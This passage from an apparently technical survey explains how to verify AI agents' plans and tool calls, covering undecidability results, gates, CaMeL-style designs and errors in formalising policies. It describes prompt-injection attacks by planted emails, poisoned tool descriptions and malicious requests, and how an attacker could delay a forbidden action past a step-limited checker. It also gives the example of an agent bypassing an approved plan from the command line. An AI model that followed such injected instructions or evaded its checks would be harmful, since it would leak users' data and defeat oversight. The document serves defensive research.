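Except for the policy that no program satisfies, every policy in the first row also belongs to the second, and every policy in the second also belongs to the third. Exactly which policies rewriting can enforce depends on what counts as equivalent behaviour. Hamlen and colleagues prove that, under at least one natural definition of equivalence, the set of policies rewriting can enforce matches none of the standard classes of undecidable problems.

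### What a checker can confirm

Since no checker can always answer, Pérez-Acle asks for less. A checker may search forever on some programs, but every verdict it gives must rest on finite evidence that a machine can check. A set of programs is "confirmable" if such a checker eventually recognises every member and never accepts a non-member by mistake. The first theorem applies this test to three kinds of rule:

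| Rule | Violations confirmable? | Compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition: never do $X$ | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: same output whatever the secret | No | No |
| Response: every request eventually gets an answer | No | No |
| Any of these, judged on the first $T$ steps only | Yes | Yes |

The first row follows from the mailbox construction. If a plan sends the forbidden email, running it long enough will show that. But a method that cleared every safe plan and no unsafe ones could also identify every program that never halts, which no method can do.

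For confidentiality, the example is a program that writes to an outside caterer. If the mailbox contains no merger news, the program immediately sends "lunch is at noon". If there is merger news, it first simulates $M$ and sends the same message only if $M$ stops. If $M$ never stops, the caterer can learn something from the silence, so the program leaks exactly when $M$ runs forever. No checker can confirm every leak of this kind, because a message that has not arrived may only be late. Two traces with different messages still prove a leak, as in the earlier example of noon and one o'clock. No checker can confirm every compliant program either, because a program that simulates $M$ and then publishes the secret is safe exactly when $M$ never stops.

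For similar reasons, no checker can confirm exactly the programs that obey the response rule, or flag exactly those that break it. One program handles request number $n$ by simulating $M$ for $n$ steps, then hangs if $M$ has stopped and answers otherwise. It answers every request exactly when $M$ runs forever. A second program answers only after $M$ stops, so it breaks the rule exactly when $M$ runs forever.

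Pérez-Acle's second theorem describes which sets of programs are confirmable when a rule concerns only visible behaviour. Let $\beta$ stand for a finite record of visible events on finitely many inputs. A set $C$ is confirmable exactly when

$$C = \{\,p : p \text{ extends some } \beta \in \mathcal{B}\,\}$$

for some collection $\mathcal{B}$ of records that a program can list. "Extends" means that the program does everything in the record, in the same order, and possibly more afterwards. So the evidence has to be something the program visibly does, and nothing it does later may change the verdict. "On this input, the program logs its purpose before it writes anything" has that form. "The program never writes" does not, because a program that has done nothing so far may still be about to write. People who write policies can sometimes use this by requiring a visible step where they would otherwise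 have prohibited something.

A checker is sound if it never approves a program that can break the rule. For any sound checker of prohibitions, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the checker cannot approve. The program searches for evidence on which the checker would approve the program itself, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. Approval would therefore make the program unsafe, so a sound checker never approves it, the search never succeeds, and the program never performs the forbidden action. The program is only slightly longer than the checker, so if more rules are added to the checker, a slightly longer safe program exists that it still cannot approve.

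### The cost of a time limit

Many systems stop a program after a set time. With a limit of $T$ steps, every rule in the table becomes decidable, because the checker can run the program for $T$ steps in a sandbox, where its actions have no outside effect.

Pérez-Acle's third theorem shows that checking a program cannot always be much faster than running it. A program can run the checker on its own code, then perform the forbidden action if the verdict is "safe" and do nothing otherwise. If the verdict arrives with enough time left to act, it is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take roughly $T$ steps on this program, up to a constant factor, which is about as long as running it in the sandbox. The program's length grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

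Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight checkers, at eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the whole run was right every time. Each of the other seven, including one that simulated half the run, was wrong at every limit about the program built against it.

The fourth theorem concerns what a gatekeeper can still promise. Let $P$ be the set of all safe programs and $O$ the smaller set that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. It needs a list $A$ with

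$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P$$

A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet its obligations exactly when some decidable set $A$ fits between $O$ and $P$. For Michelle, $O$ might contain the plans that fetch mail, summarise it and return the summary, while $A$ contains every plan made only of those three operations. The gatekeeper can easily check whether a plan is in $A$ without settling Goldbach's conjecture. But if $O$ includes every safe program, $A$ would have to equal $P$, and no such gatekeeper exists.

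### How often random programs cause trouble

The proofs rely on programs built to be difficult. To see how common difficult programs are, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. A basic test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and approved it if nothing forbidden had happened.

Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and their median first violation came between steps 2 and 6, depending on program length. An 8-step test missed none of the unsafe programs at the shortest length but missed 30.2% at the longest. A 32-step test missed 0.2% at the longest length, and a 128-step test missed none at any length.

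Longer tests did not help in the same way with confidentiality. The share of compliant programs that the test wrongly rejected stopped falling at 64 steps and stayed between 0.03% and 0.37%, depending on program length. At 4,096 steps, the test rejected 5,434 compliant programs. Each published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret, but at different speeds, so the two outputs differed whenever the test stopped.

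These programs are random strings of instructions, and the error counts exclude those that nobody could classify. Code written by a language model is longer and has a purpose, so the percentages do not apply to it. The results show that undecidability by itself does not make most small programs hard to judge.

### Limits for gates on tool calls

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the theory of monitors to agents whose tool calls cannot be undone. Its examples come from an assistant that handles email and payments. The assistant must not send personal data to unapproved recipients, transfer more than a set amount to anyone in a day, or send anything after the user withdraws permission.

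Ray's gate must never let a violation through, and it must leave every compliant run unchanged. Such a gate exists exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate can always decide whether the calls so far, plus the proposed one, are still acceptable. The payment limit and the withdrawn permission qualify, because the gate can check the first with a running total and the second with a single flag.

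In some earlier theories, a monitor can hold actions back and release them later. It can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. Ray's gate cannot enforce this rule, because if it lets the payment through, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may disrupt a run that would have complied.

Undecidability also arises in analysing the policy itself. A company might ask whether its rules could ever block anything, since a rule that never applies is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no procedure can always answer this if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, because two such counters can imitate any computer. Even then, enforcing the rules on the next call can be easy. The question becomes decidable, under a few further restrictions, if counters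 only go up and the rules compare each one only with fixed limits. Such rules can still cover payment limits and withdrawn permissions.

The theorem also assumes that the gate has correct answers to questions such as "does this email contain personal data?". In practice, a language model often has to judge. Ray ran an agent through 949 test episodes with and without such a judge. With the judge, successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the gate blocked 78% of calls and the task completion rate fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. Blocking a call changes the agent's next action, sometimes to a harmful one.

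### Objections to the theorem

The most common objection is that real computers are finite, which does remove the undecidability but leaves a check that would take too long to run. A program with $m$ bits of memory and no outside input has at most $2^m$ states. If it takes more than $2^m$ steps, it has repeated a state and will repeat the same cycle forever, so running it for that long settles whether it halts. With 300 bits, less than 40 bytes, $2^m$ already exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

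Pérez-Acle's time-limit theorem gives a bound of about $2^m$ steps for even the cleverest checker, but only if the checker must also be right about programs that use more than $m$ bits. For programs confined to $m$ bits, Pérez-Acle instead proves that the checker needs roughly $m$ bits of memory or more. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, classifies checking a fixed finite system as PSPACE-hard in the worst case, and nobody knows an efficient method for PSPACE-hard problems. Chess, similarly, has a finite number of positions, around $10^{44}$, and a perfect answer for each, but nobody can work through them all.

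Gumbau Mezquita adds that the question becomes undecidable again if a guarantee must cover every possible finite machine. This matters less to a company that runs its agent's programs on one known server.

The theorem holds even if hard cases are rare, as the random programs suggest. Their rarity means a checker will struggle less often, but how much that helps in practice depends on the type of checker. If a checker approves anything that behaves well for 1,000 steps, an attacker only has to delay the forbidden email until step 1,001, and may be able to use a prompt injection to get the agent to write that program. A sound checker would never approve it, and if hard cases are rare, would only occasionally refuse a safe program.

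The company could also make its agent write simpler programs. This is the only one of the objections that the proof doesn't cover, because the proof needs a language in which a plan can simulate any other program. Without unlimited loops, a plan can't include the simulation step. Pérez-Acle used ordinary graph algorithms to classify all 2,744 possible three-state models exactly. However, the agent could no longer write programs that the simpler language can't express.

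Finally, a checker may refuse whatever it cannot prove safe. This is consistent with the theorem, because preventing harm does not require judging every program correctly. Linux already uses such a checker for small programs that extend its core. The drawback is that the checker also refuses some good programs, and a crude one can refuse many. When Pérez-Acle admitted only models that contained no forbidden operation, the share of safe models admitted fell from 71.9% with three states to 47.3% with five. For confidentiality, admitting only models that never publish anything let through 35.3% with three states and 10.9% with five. A better checker would admit more. An agent can also rewrite a refused program more plainly, which the theorem does not rule out.

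### Checking a program or the model that wrote it

Alfonseca and colleagues applied the halting construction to the AI system itself, arguing that nobody can guarantee that an arbitrary superintelligent program will not harm people. Fox disputes part of this, because whether a machine is safely contained may depend on how it works as well as on its output. For example, it might write a secret into its memory and then erase it, giving an observer a chance to read it in between. Containment would then be a syntactic property, so Rice's theorem would not apply, which leaves open whether containment is decidable. Fox accepts that harm defined by outputs alone is undecidable.

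These results concern checkers that must work for every possible machine, and do not rule out a proof about a particular machine. A language model with fixed weights and a limited input length is a single finite system. According to Gumbau Mezquita, Melo and colleagues (2025) propose building AI systems only from finite designs that are certain to stop, so that exhaustive checking is possible in principle. Gumbau Mezquita replies that the checking may still be intractable, and that a guarantee may no longer hold if the system rewrites itself. If a method of self-modification turns at least some safe programs into unsafe ones, under certain technical conditions no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next modification will preserve its safety. The developers can check the new version afterwards, but that is too late to decide whether to allow the change.

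Checking a generated program is a much smaller task than proving something about the model, because the proof would have to cover everything the model might write in response to any input. The generated program is a fixed text, and Pérez-Acle points out that it can be treated as deterministic even if the model generated it randomly. The check does not require trusting the model or knowing how it works, but approval covers only that program, so the agent's next program needs its own check.

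## Which plans can be verified before they run, and how?

No checker can judge every possible program, but a company can restrict the language its agent writes plans in, so that the plans stay simple enough to analyse. Or it can allow a richer language and use a sound verifier, which never approves an unsafe plan but rejects some safe ones. Most working systems do some of both.

A language model can also act as the verifier. Dantas and colleagues describe one such critic that caught as many as 90% of faulty steps without false alarms. They also warn that a model that writes an unsafe plan can defend it when asked to review it, so a critic's approval doesn't prove that a plan is safe.

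### Four forms of plan

| Form of plan | Example | What a checker can decide | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Fetch, summarise, return | Any rule about calls that an automaton can express | One pass through the list |
| Finite graph with branches | Escalate urgent mail, otherwise draft a reply | The same, for every route through the graph | Size of the graph times size of the automaton |
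| Loops with a fixed limit | Label each of at most 50 messages | The same, if the data are also finite | Grows with the limit, sometimes exponentially |
| General program | Repeat until some condition holds | Some plans only | Depends on the method; a search for a proof may never end |

A plan that is a fixed list of calls is as easy to check as a trace. For Michelle's three-step plan, the verifier feeds the names of the calls into the same automaton an auditor would use on the trace afterwards.

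If a loop has a fixed limit, the verifier can replace the loop with copies of its body, such as 50 copies of a labelling step. The limit must not depend on the input. Suppose a plan reads a number $N$ from an email, simulates some program $M$ for $N$ steps, and forwards the mailbox to an outsider if $M$ has stopped by then. This plan always finishes, but it is safe for every possible email exactly when $M$ never stops, so a verifier that could decide the safety of all such plans would have to solve the halting problem.

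A verifier can avoid copying the loop if it has an invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and that every pass preserves, such as "Nothing has gone to an outside address." The verifier then examines a single pass, and its conclusion holds for any number of passes. But someone has to find the invariant. Dantas and colleagues describe systems in which a language model writes the invariants along with the code, and an automated verifier called Dafny checks them before compilation.

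For general programs, type checking takes less work but is coarser. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes programs in a restricted version of the programming language Scala. The compiler records in each function's type which files, network connections and other resources the function can reach. Secret data arrives in a wrapper, and the agent can process the contents only with functions that can't reach any of these resources. For example, the compiler accepts a function that converts the secret text to capitals but rejects one that writes it to a file.

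The compiler only has to determine what a function could reach, not what it will do, so it also rejects a function that mentions the file only in a branch that never executes. The restricted language leaves out features such as unchecked type conversions, which could hide a resource from the compiler. In Odersky and colleagues' experiments, agents wrote code in this language with no significant loss in task performance.

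Static analysis normally needs the whole plan in advance. The Scala system is a partial exception because it compiles each piece of code when the agent submits it, so the agent can see a result before writing the next piece.

### Checking branches without listing every path

A plan with 20 independent yes-or-no branches has $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ paths. A verifier can avoid listing them all by merging paths where branches rejoin. It tracks a symbolic state, which is one description that covers many concrete situations, such as "mail read, nothing sent outside". If two paths reach the same step with the same symbolic state, the same later actions would break the rule on both, so the verifier follows only one of them.

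For the mailbox rule, the symbolic state is simply the state of the automaton. Let $V$ be the set of steps in the graph and $Q$ the set of automaton states. The verifier explores pairs $(v, q)$, and there are at most

$$|V| \cdot |Q|$$

of these. If each of the 20 branches adds a decision and two alternatives, the graph has about 60 steps. With three automaton states, the verifier examines at most 180 pairs instead of a million paths.

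Merging can discard information that would have shown a plan to be safe:

```
1. if urgent:      emails = fetch_mail()
2. if not urgent:  send_email(to: caterer, body: "lunch is at noon")
```

No run executes both calls. But a verifier that doesn't track the value of `urgent` after line 1 will find a path that fetches mail and then writes to the outside caterer, and will reject the plan. The verifier can track the value, but this doubles the number of states, and 20 such conditions may again produce a million combinations. A solver can often handle them together in one formula, though the general problem is NP-complete.

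### Workflow graphs in practice

Many companies already write their agents' workflows as graphs. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts these graphs automatically from four popular frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. The tool runs six structural checks, such as whether every step can reach an exit. It also compiles rules about the order of events into automata and explores the pairs described above.

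In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary email but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. Urgent mail still gets an answer, but replies to ordinary mail are silently left as drafts. A runtime check would not detect the problem until an ordinary email arrived. The graph check finds the dead end immediately and prints the path to it.

Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows they wrote themselves. Five (27%) had structural defects, and ten (55%) broke a rule that every workflow must include a human step. The researchers deliberately built defects into the collection, so these percentages don't measure how common such defects are in real systems. They also concede that some of the ten workflows may not need a human.

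The rule about human steps is weak because one human step anywhere in the graph satisfies it. A stricter optional check deletes all human steps from the graph and tests whether a sensitive tool is still reachable, which would mean that some path to the tool bypasses the human.

Xavier and colleagues compared the graph check with trace checking by generating ten random traces from each workflow and checking them against 15 policies. The graph check found every use of a forbidden tool and every missing follow-up step that appeared in the traces. It also found a violation that did not appear in them, a missing human review after drafting an email. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph of 5,000 steps.

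The tool can still misread a workflow. In LangGraph, it recognises a human step by the word "human" in the step's name, so it would classify a step called "manager approval" as a call to a language model. It also treats every branch as possible, and Xavier and colleagues did not measure how many false alarms this causes.

### Generate, verify, then execute

A developer writes a workflow graph once, but an agent like Michelle's needs a new plan for each request. Meijer proposes that the model generate the plan, a verifier check it, and a separate program execute it. Similarly, Java and .NET have long verified compiled code from unknown sources before running it.

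The model writes the plan in a restricted format before it sees any data. This keeps instructions separate from data, which is also how programmers defend databases against malicious commands typed into a web form. An email planted by an attacker therefore can't add a step to the plan, but a misleading tool description or a malicious request still can. In one of Meijer's examples, the request ends with an instruction to always include a step that sends data to a certain address.

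To catch such steps, Meijer splits the company's rule into a source (the result of `fetch_mail`), a sink (the body of `send_email`) and a condition (a recipient outside the company). The verifier labels data from the source and follows the label through the plan:

```
1. emails  = fetch_mail()                  emails:  mailbox data
2. summary = summarize_emails(emails)      summary: mailbox data
3. send_email(to: outside address,
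              body: summary)               mailbox data reaches the sink
4. return summary
```

Line 2 passes the label on because the verifier assumes that a tool's output may contain anything from its input. The label reaches the sink at line 3 and the condition holds, so the verifier rejects the plan. Meijer notes that existing tools for finding security flaws in code, such as CodeQL and Semgrep, can search for such paths.

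To protect confidentiality, the verifier must track more than copied values. An agent that writes "lunch is at noon" or "lunch is at one" depending on news of a merger in the mailbox can reveal that news without copying anything into its message. To catch this, the verifier must also label whatever the plan does inside a branch that depends on the mailbox. The same applies to loops. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a program that fetches a web page a secret number of times, so anyone who can count the requests learns the number.

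If the plan takes the recipient's address from an email, the verifier can't determine before the plan runs whether the address is inside the company. It must either reject the plan or leave the address to a runtime check. Meijer accepts such runtime checks and compares them to the one Java makes when a program reads an array element.

Meijer's article describes a design and reports no experiment. Meijer acknowledges that nobody had formally measured whether planning everything in advance makes an agent less capable. The design now has an open-source implementation called Guardians, which normalform-ai's *guardians synergies* describes as combining source-to-sink rules, automata and conditions that the Z3 solver checks.

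### Deleting two files

A verifier can use data flow to check where information goes, but it needs tool contracts to check whether a plan does what the user asked and nothing more. A tool contract states what must be true before a tool is called and what will be true afterwards.

In Meijer's second example, a user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. The deletion tool accepts patterns, and the agent finds it shorter to plan a single call, `delete_file("*.txt")`, which deletes every text file in the folder. Let $F$ be the set of files before the plan runs, $F'$ the set afterwards, and $M(p)$ the set of file names that match a pattern $p$. A simple contract for the tool promises that

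$$F' \cap M(p) = \varnothing$$

and a simple specification of the task requires that

$$\text{foo.txt} \notin F' \quad\text{and}\quad \text{bar.txt} \notin F'$$

The agent's plan satisfies this specification. Both names match `*.txt`, so both files are gone. `notes.txt` is gone too, but the specification has no condition on it.

The remedy is a frame condition, which states what must stay the same. For the task, it is

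$$F' \setminus \{\text{foo.txt}, \text{bar.txt}\} = F \setminus \{\text{foo.txt}, \text{bar.txt}\}$$

The plan now fails the check because the verifier can produce a counterexample, a folder with a third text file. It rejects the plan even if the user's folder contains only the two files, because the proof has to cover every folder.

The tool needs a frame condition as well:

$$F' \setminus M(p) = F \setminus M(p)$$

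The condition that each call leaves other files alone is the one Meijer writes out. The verifier needs it to pass the good plan. If the agent deletes `foo.txt` and then `bar.txt`, the verifier can conclude that `notes.txt` survives only if the contract includes this condition. The condition would not stop the bad plan on its own, because that plan still removes the two files as required.

The verifier checks such a plan one call at a time, adding each tool's guarantees to the facts already established. *Soteria* (2026) automates this with Dafny. The method depends on someone remembering to write the frame conditions, which state what each call leaves unchanged. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 how hard it is to state all of these for an action.

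### Why a proof is easier to check than to find

A verifier can search for a proof that a plan is safe, or require the agent to supply one. The second option leaves the difficult work of finding the proof to the agent. A formal proof is a finite list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so the checker can test the steps in order and always finishes. Whoever searches for the proof has to choose the steps. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are $10^{20}$ possible sequences, but the checker examines only the 20 steps it is given.

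When an agent submits a proof with its plan, the checker rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it, so a mistaken or malicious agent doesn't make the method less safe. George Necula introduced this idea in the 1990s as proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that the recipient checks before running the program.

AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Meijer, gives a small example in Lean. Meijer had lost the contents of a source file to a coding agent, so the rule is that a plan must never delete a file. A plan can finish with an answer, read a file and continue, or remove a file and continue. The rules for proving that a plan deletes nothing are:

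```
finish(answer)         always qualifies
read(file, next)       qualifies if next(contents) qualifies
                       for every possible contents
remove(file, next)     no rule, so it never qualifies
```

A three-line proof shows that a plan that reads the file and reports its length deletes nothing. The second rule makes the proof cover every possible file, including one with planted instructions. The proof does not rule out the plan revealing the file's contents, and it would not hold if the program that executes the plan secretly deleted files while reading them.

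Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, ask for one proof per call instead of one for the whole plan. In their example, a travel agent has a budget of 2,000 euros. To book a hotel for 900 euros, it must prove that the booking, including fees, keeps the total within the budget. It can then read the reply and decide what to do next, so it never needs a complete plan. The rule can also be too complicated for a gate to decide by itself, because the gate only checks the agent's proof.

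### Verifying the policy instead of the plan

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, apply formal verification to the code of the gate. Before the agent runs, a language model turns a request such as "no emails to addresses outside the company" into a short Python function that allows or denies an action. It also writes formal conditions that the function should satisfy. The system asks the user about ambiguities, tests the function, and passes it to a program verifier called Nagini, which tries to prove

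$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\; p \;\{C_{\text{post}}\}$$

The proof must show that if the conditions $C_{\text{pre}}$ hold before the function $p$ runs, the conditions $C_{\text{post}}$ hold afterwards. If the proof fails, the model revises the code. During the run, the function checks each action before it executes. The agent doesn't need a plan, but the proof covers only the function.

On Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated attacks on agents, about half or more of the attacks succeeded against four undefended models. None succeeded with VeriGuard or with a simpler guard, in which a language model judged each action against the policy. The task completion rate was 12.5 to 23.1 percentage points higher with VeriGuard than with the simpler guard, depending on the model.

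The results don't show that the proof contributed to security. When Miculicich and colleagues added the components one at a time, the generated function alone cut the attack success rate from 53.5% to about 10%. The rate reached zero once they added validation and testing, before they added formal verification.

The response to a violation mattered more. Ending the task stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. Asking the agent for a new plan preserved its usefulness but let 11.9% of attacks through, because the agent could ignore the request. Blocking the offending tool call and asking for a new plan stopped every attack, and the agent completed 63% of its tasks.

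The proof doesn't cover two steps. A language model writes the formal conditions, so the user has to confirm that they match the request. A model also extracts the function's inputs from the agent's messages during the run. If it extracts the wrong recipient, the function will return the wrong decision even if its code is correct.

*NOMOS* (2026) uses a much simpler check on rules that a model drafted from a written policy. It compares each rule with the published list of tools and their arguments, which takes milliseconds and requires no theorem prover. The check repaired or rejected 29 of 79 draft rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a shop. Some of these rules referred to an argument that the tool did not have, and would have blocked the tool permanently.

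### CaMeL: a program written before the data arrive

The best-known system that fixes a plan in advance is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. A "privileged" language model reads only the user's request, which CaMeL assumes to be trustworthy, and writes a program in a restricted version of Python. A second, "quarantined" model reads untrusted text and extracts information from it, but has no access to tools. A plan might look like this:

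```
1. messages = read_channel_messages("general")
2. address  = quarantined model: find Bob's address in messages
3. send_direct_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

A planted message can't change these steps, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments' labels and may refuse the call, for example because the address came from an untrusted message. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a formal model of this design, in which changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value labeled as trusted.

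CaMeL commits to a program before reading any untrusted data, but its policies depend on real values, so it checks them during the run and does not verify the program in advance.

Tallam and Miller give CaMeL's original task-completion rate on AgentDojo as 67%. In a later test, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, compared it with an undefended agent on four benchmarks. These are their results with the model Qwen3-max:

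| Benchmark | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed, undefended | Harmless tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (instructions planted in data) | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 43.1% |
| ASB (planted instructions and poisoned memory) | 40.2% | 10.4% | 71.5% | 45.3% |
| MCPTox (poisoned tool descriptions) | 38.1% | 12.3% | 67.2% | 44.4% |
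| AgentLAB (attacks spread over many steps) | 76.3% | 35.2% | 62.4% | 40.1% |

On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against CaMeL with any of the four models tested. The weaker result on MCPTox is consistent with Meijer's warning about tool descriptions.

CaMeL completed about a third fewer harmless tasks than the undefended agent, and on a subset of tasks it took almost 13 times as long. Li and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own defence, which also stopped every AgentDojo attack but completed 64.3% of its harmless tasks. They used the same model for planning and quarantine, so CaMeL might do better with a stronger planner.

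Experiments by Nikolaou and colleagues help explain why CaMeL fails some tasks. They ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 AgentDojo tasks, without attacks, and it completed 49. In 22 of the failures, the program ran but did not do what the user wanted. In the other 26, a policy blocked a harmless plan. Better models should reduce the planning mistakes but not the number of blocked plans, which result from the policies.

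Other researchers have extended the design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies it to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the program must include branches for whatever might appear. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adapts it to groups of agents and compares the result with the original on five models. Tallam and Miller consider the restricted Python hard to analyse and want to replace it with a simpler language that has only bounded loops and plain conditions.

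CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds the verification step that CaMeL lacks. It converts the program into a finite graph, labels the data, and checks every path against a rule before the first tool call. It treats each loop as a free choice between repeating and exiting, which keeps the graph finite but makes the verifier reject some safe programs. If the check fails, the verifier returns a path that breaks the rule, and the privileged model uses that path to repair the program.

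CaMeLoT can also check obligations, such as "every incident ticket must eventually be resolved or escalated", which CaMeL's policies cannot express because they examine one call at a time. In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans for a security team, CaMeLoT rejected all seven, while a simplified CaMeL rejected one. Nikolaou and colleagues expected this result because they had mostly chosen rules that CaMeL could not express.

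Twenty-two of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies could be checked in advance. The other six depend on facts that exist only during the run, such as who has access to a shared file when the agent is about to send it.

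## What can still go wrong after a plan has been verified?

A verifier's approval is conditional. Michelle's plan keeps her mailbox inside the company only if five assumptions hold, and each can fail without any error in the proof:

| Assumption | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| The specification matches what people meant | It forbids outside emails but not calendar invitations, which can carry the same text |
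| Every tool obeys its contract | `summarize_emails` also uploads its input to an analytics service |
| Nothing relevant changes between the check and the call | An internal mailing list gains an outside member after the verifier approves the plan |
| The plan is acceptable whatever a model call inside it returns | The plan deletes messages that a model labels as spam, and the model mislabels a contract |
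| The harness runs the approved plan and nothing else | The summary step fails, and the agent finishes the job from the command line |

### Specifications that are well formed but wrong

If the specification is wrong, a verifier can approve an unsafe plan and give a valid proof for it. A program can check whether a specification follows the grammar of its formal language, but it can't check in the same way whether the specification matches what someone meant, because that intention exists only in ordinary language or in someone's head.

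Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) measured this gap in *Planetarium* by having language models turn English descriptions of simple tasks, such as stacking blocks, into problem files in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Each file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% were syntactically valid and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% described the right problem. In roughly 70% of cases, a planner would therefore have found a correct plan for the wrong task.

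Two files can describe the same problem in different ways. In a world of three blocks, "A on B and B on C" implies that C is on the table, so the goal can state that fact or omit it. Zuo and colleagues therefore turned each file into a graph of objects and facts and added every fact the goal implied. They then looked for a renaming of the objects that made the two graphs identical.

The GPT-4o result is now history. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, ran newer models on about 60 Planetarium tasks and let them revise each file up to twice after automated feedback:

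| Model | Correct | Correct when shown a worked example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

The feedback explains little of the improvement, since 93% to 98% of the two stronger models' first drafts were already correct. But Planetarium covers only three simple domains, and its descriptions are close to the formal version. On tasks with durations and quantities, the automated checks accepted at least 93% of the same two models' files, but only 7% to 25% of the files matched the reference. The true error rate is unknown because the comparison is so strict that a file can fail to match without being wrong.

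One of the automated checks was a language model critic. Rosa and colleagues judged 24 files by hand, and the critic's verdicts matched theirs on 13. It accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones.

Models also do well with informal language when the task is narrow. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from employees of their company, most of them written by people who had never used PDDL. Six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly. The researchers supplied the domain description, so the models had to translate only the goal. Half of the goals could not be expressed in that domain, but each model still produced a formal goal for two to four of those 45. These errors are especially risky because the output looks like a successful translation.

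### Translating company policies

Policies are harder to test than planning problems because there is usually no reference version to compare them with. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translates an 88-rule policy for medical-record agents into Cedar, a language for access rules. A program checks each draft for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and a language model judges whether the draft has the right meaning.

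Other researchers had earlier coded 23 of the 88 rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed 300 recorded runs that broke none of those 23, and their automatically translated rules blocked 167 of them. The automatic translation covers more of the policy, but the test doesn't show that the blocks were right. The rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record, but a faulty rule that blocked every change would have blocked all 86.

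Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, show how much room a single sentence leaves. "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated" could mean any of these, from strictest to loosest:

1. Both sides present certificates, and the request carries a signed token that authorises payments.
2. Both sides present certificates.
3. The request carries any valid credential.

Acar and Goldweber don't require an exact match with the intention. Let $I$ be the intended rule and $\varphi$ the formula. If the company enforces $\varphi$, it needs

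$$\varphi \Rightarrow I$$

so that whatever passes the check also satisfies the intention. If the company relies on $\varphi$ as an assumption about somebody else's system, it needs the reverse, $I \Rightarrow \varphi$, so that it assumes no more than the other side promised. A formula that is too strict to enforce comfortably may block harmless actions, but it won't let a violation through.

One method uses a solver to sort candidate formulas for a sentence by strictness. A language model then judges only whether the extra cases that a looser formula allows still satisfy the sentence. Experts reviewed the results for 20 security properties at Amazon Web Services and found no unsafe choices. Choosing the most common candidate instead was unsafe for five of the 20. On another 152 statements, the method made at least three unsafe choices.

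*AudAgent* (2025) also uses majority voting among several language models to formalise privacy policies, and it leaves human review optional. Models can misread a policy in the same way, so their agreement is a poor substitute for human review.

### Tools that do more than their descriptions

Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a server describes each tool in ordinary language. The model receives the description but not the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19,200 descriptions with the corresponding code and found a mismatch in 9.93%. Most of the mismatched tools came from a small fraction of the 2,214 servers.

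In their opening example, a tool described as a weather query also saves the city to a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. If $E_{\text{actual}}$ is the set of effects the code has and $E_{\text{declared}}$ the set in the description, the tool is honest about its side effects only when

$$E_{\text{actual}} \subseteq E_{\text{declared}}$$

A proof that a plan leaves everything else unchanged depends on this condition for every tool in the plan.

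The 9.93% includes mismatches other than hidden side effects. The most common was a description that overstated what the code could do, which is more likely to make a task fail than to leak data. The figure also includes errors by the language model that made the comparisons. To reduce these errors, Shi and colleagues asked the model once whether the description and code agreed and once whether they disagreed, then had it resolve any conflict between the two answers.

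Other descriptions are too poor to turn into a contract. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found 3,449 cases where a description gave a parameter the wrong meaning and 3,093 where it did not describe what the tool returns.

### Changes between the check and the call

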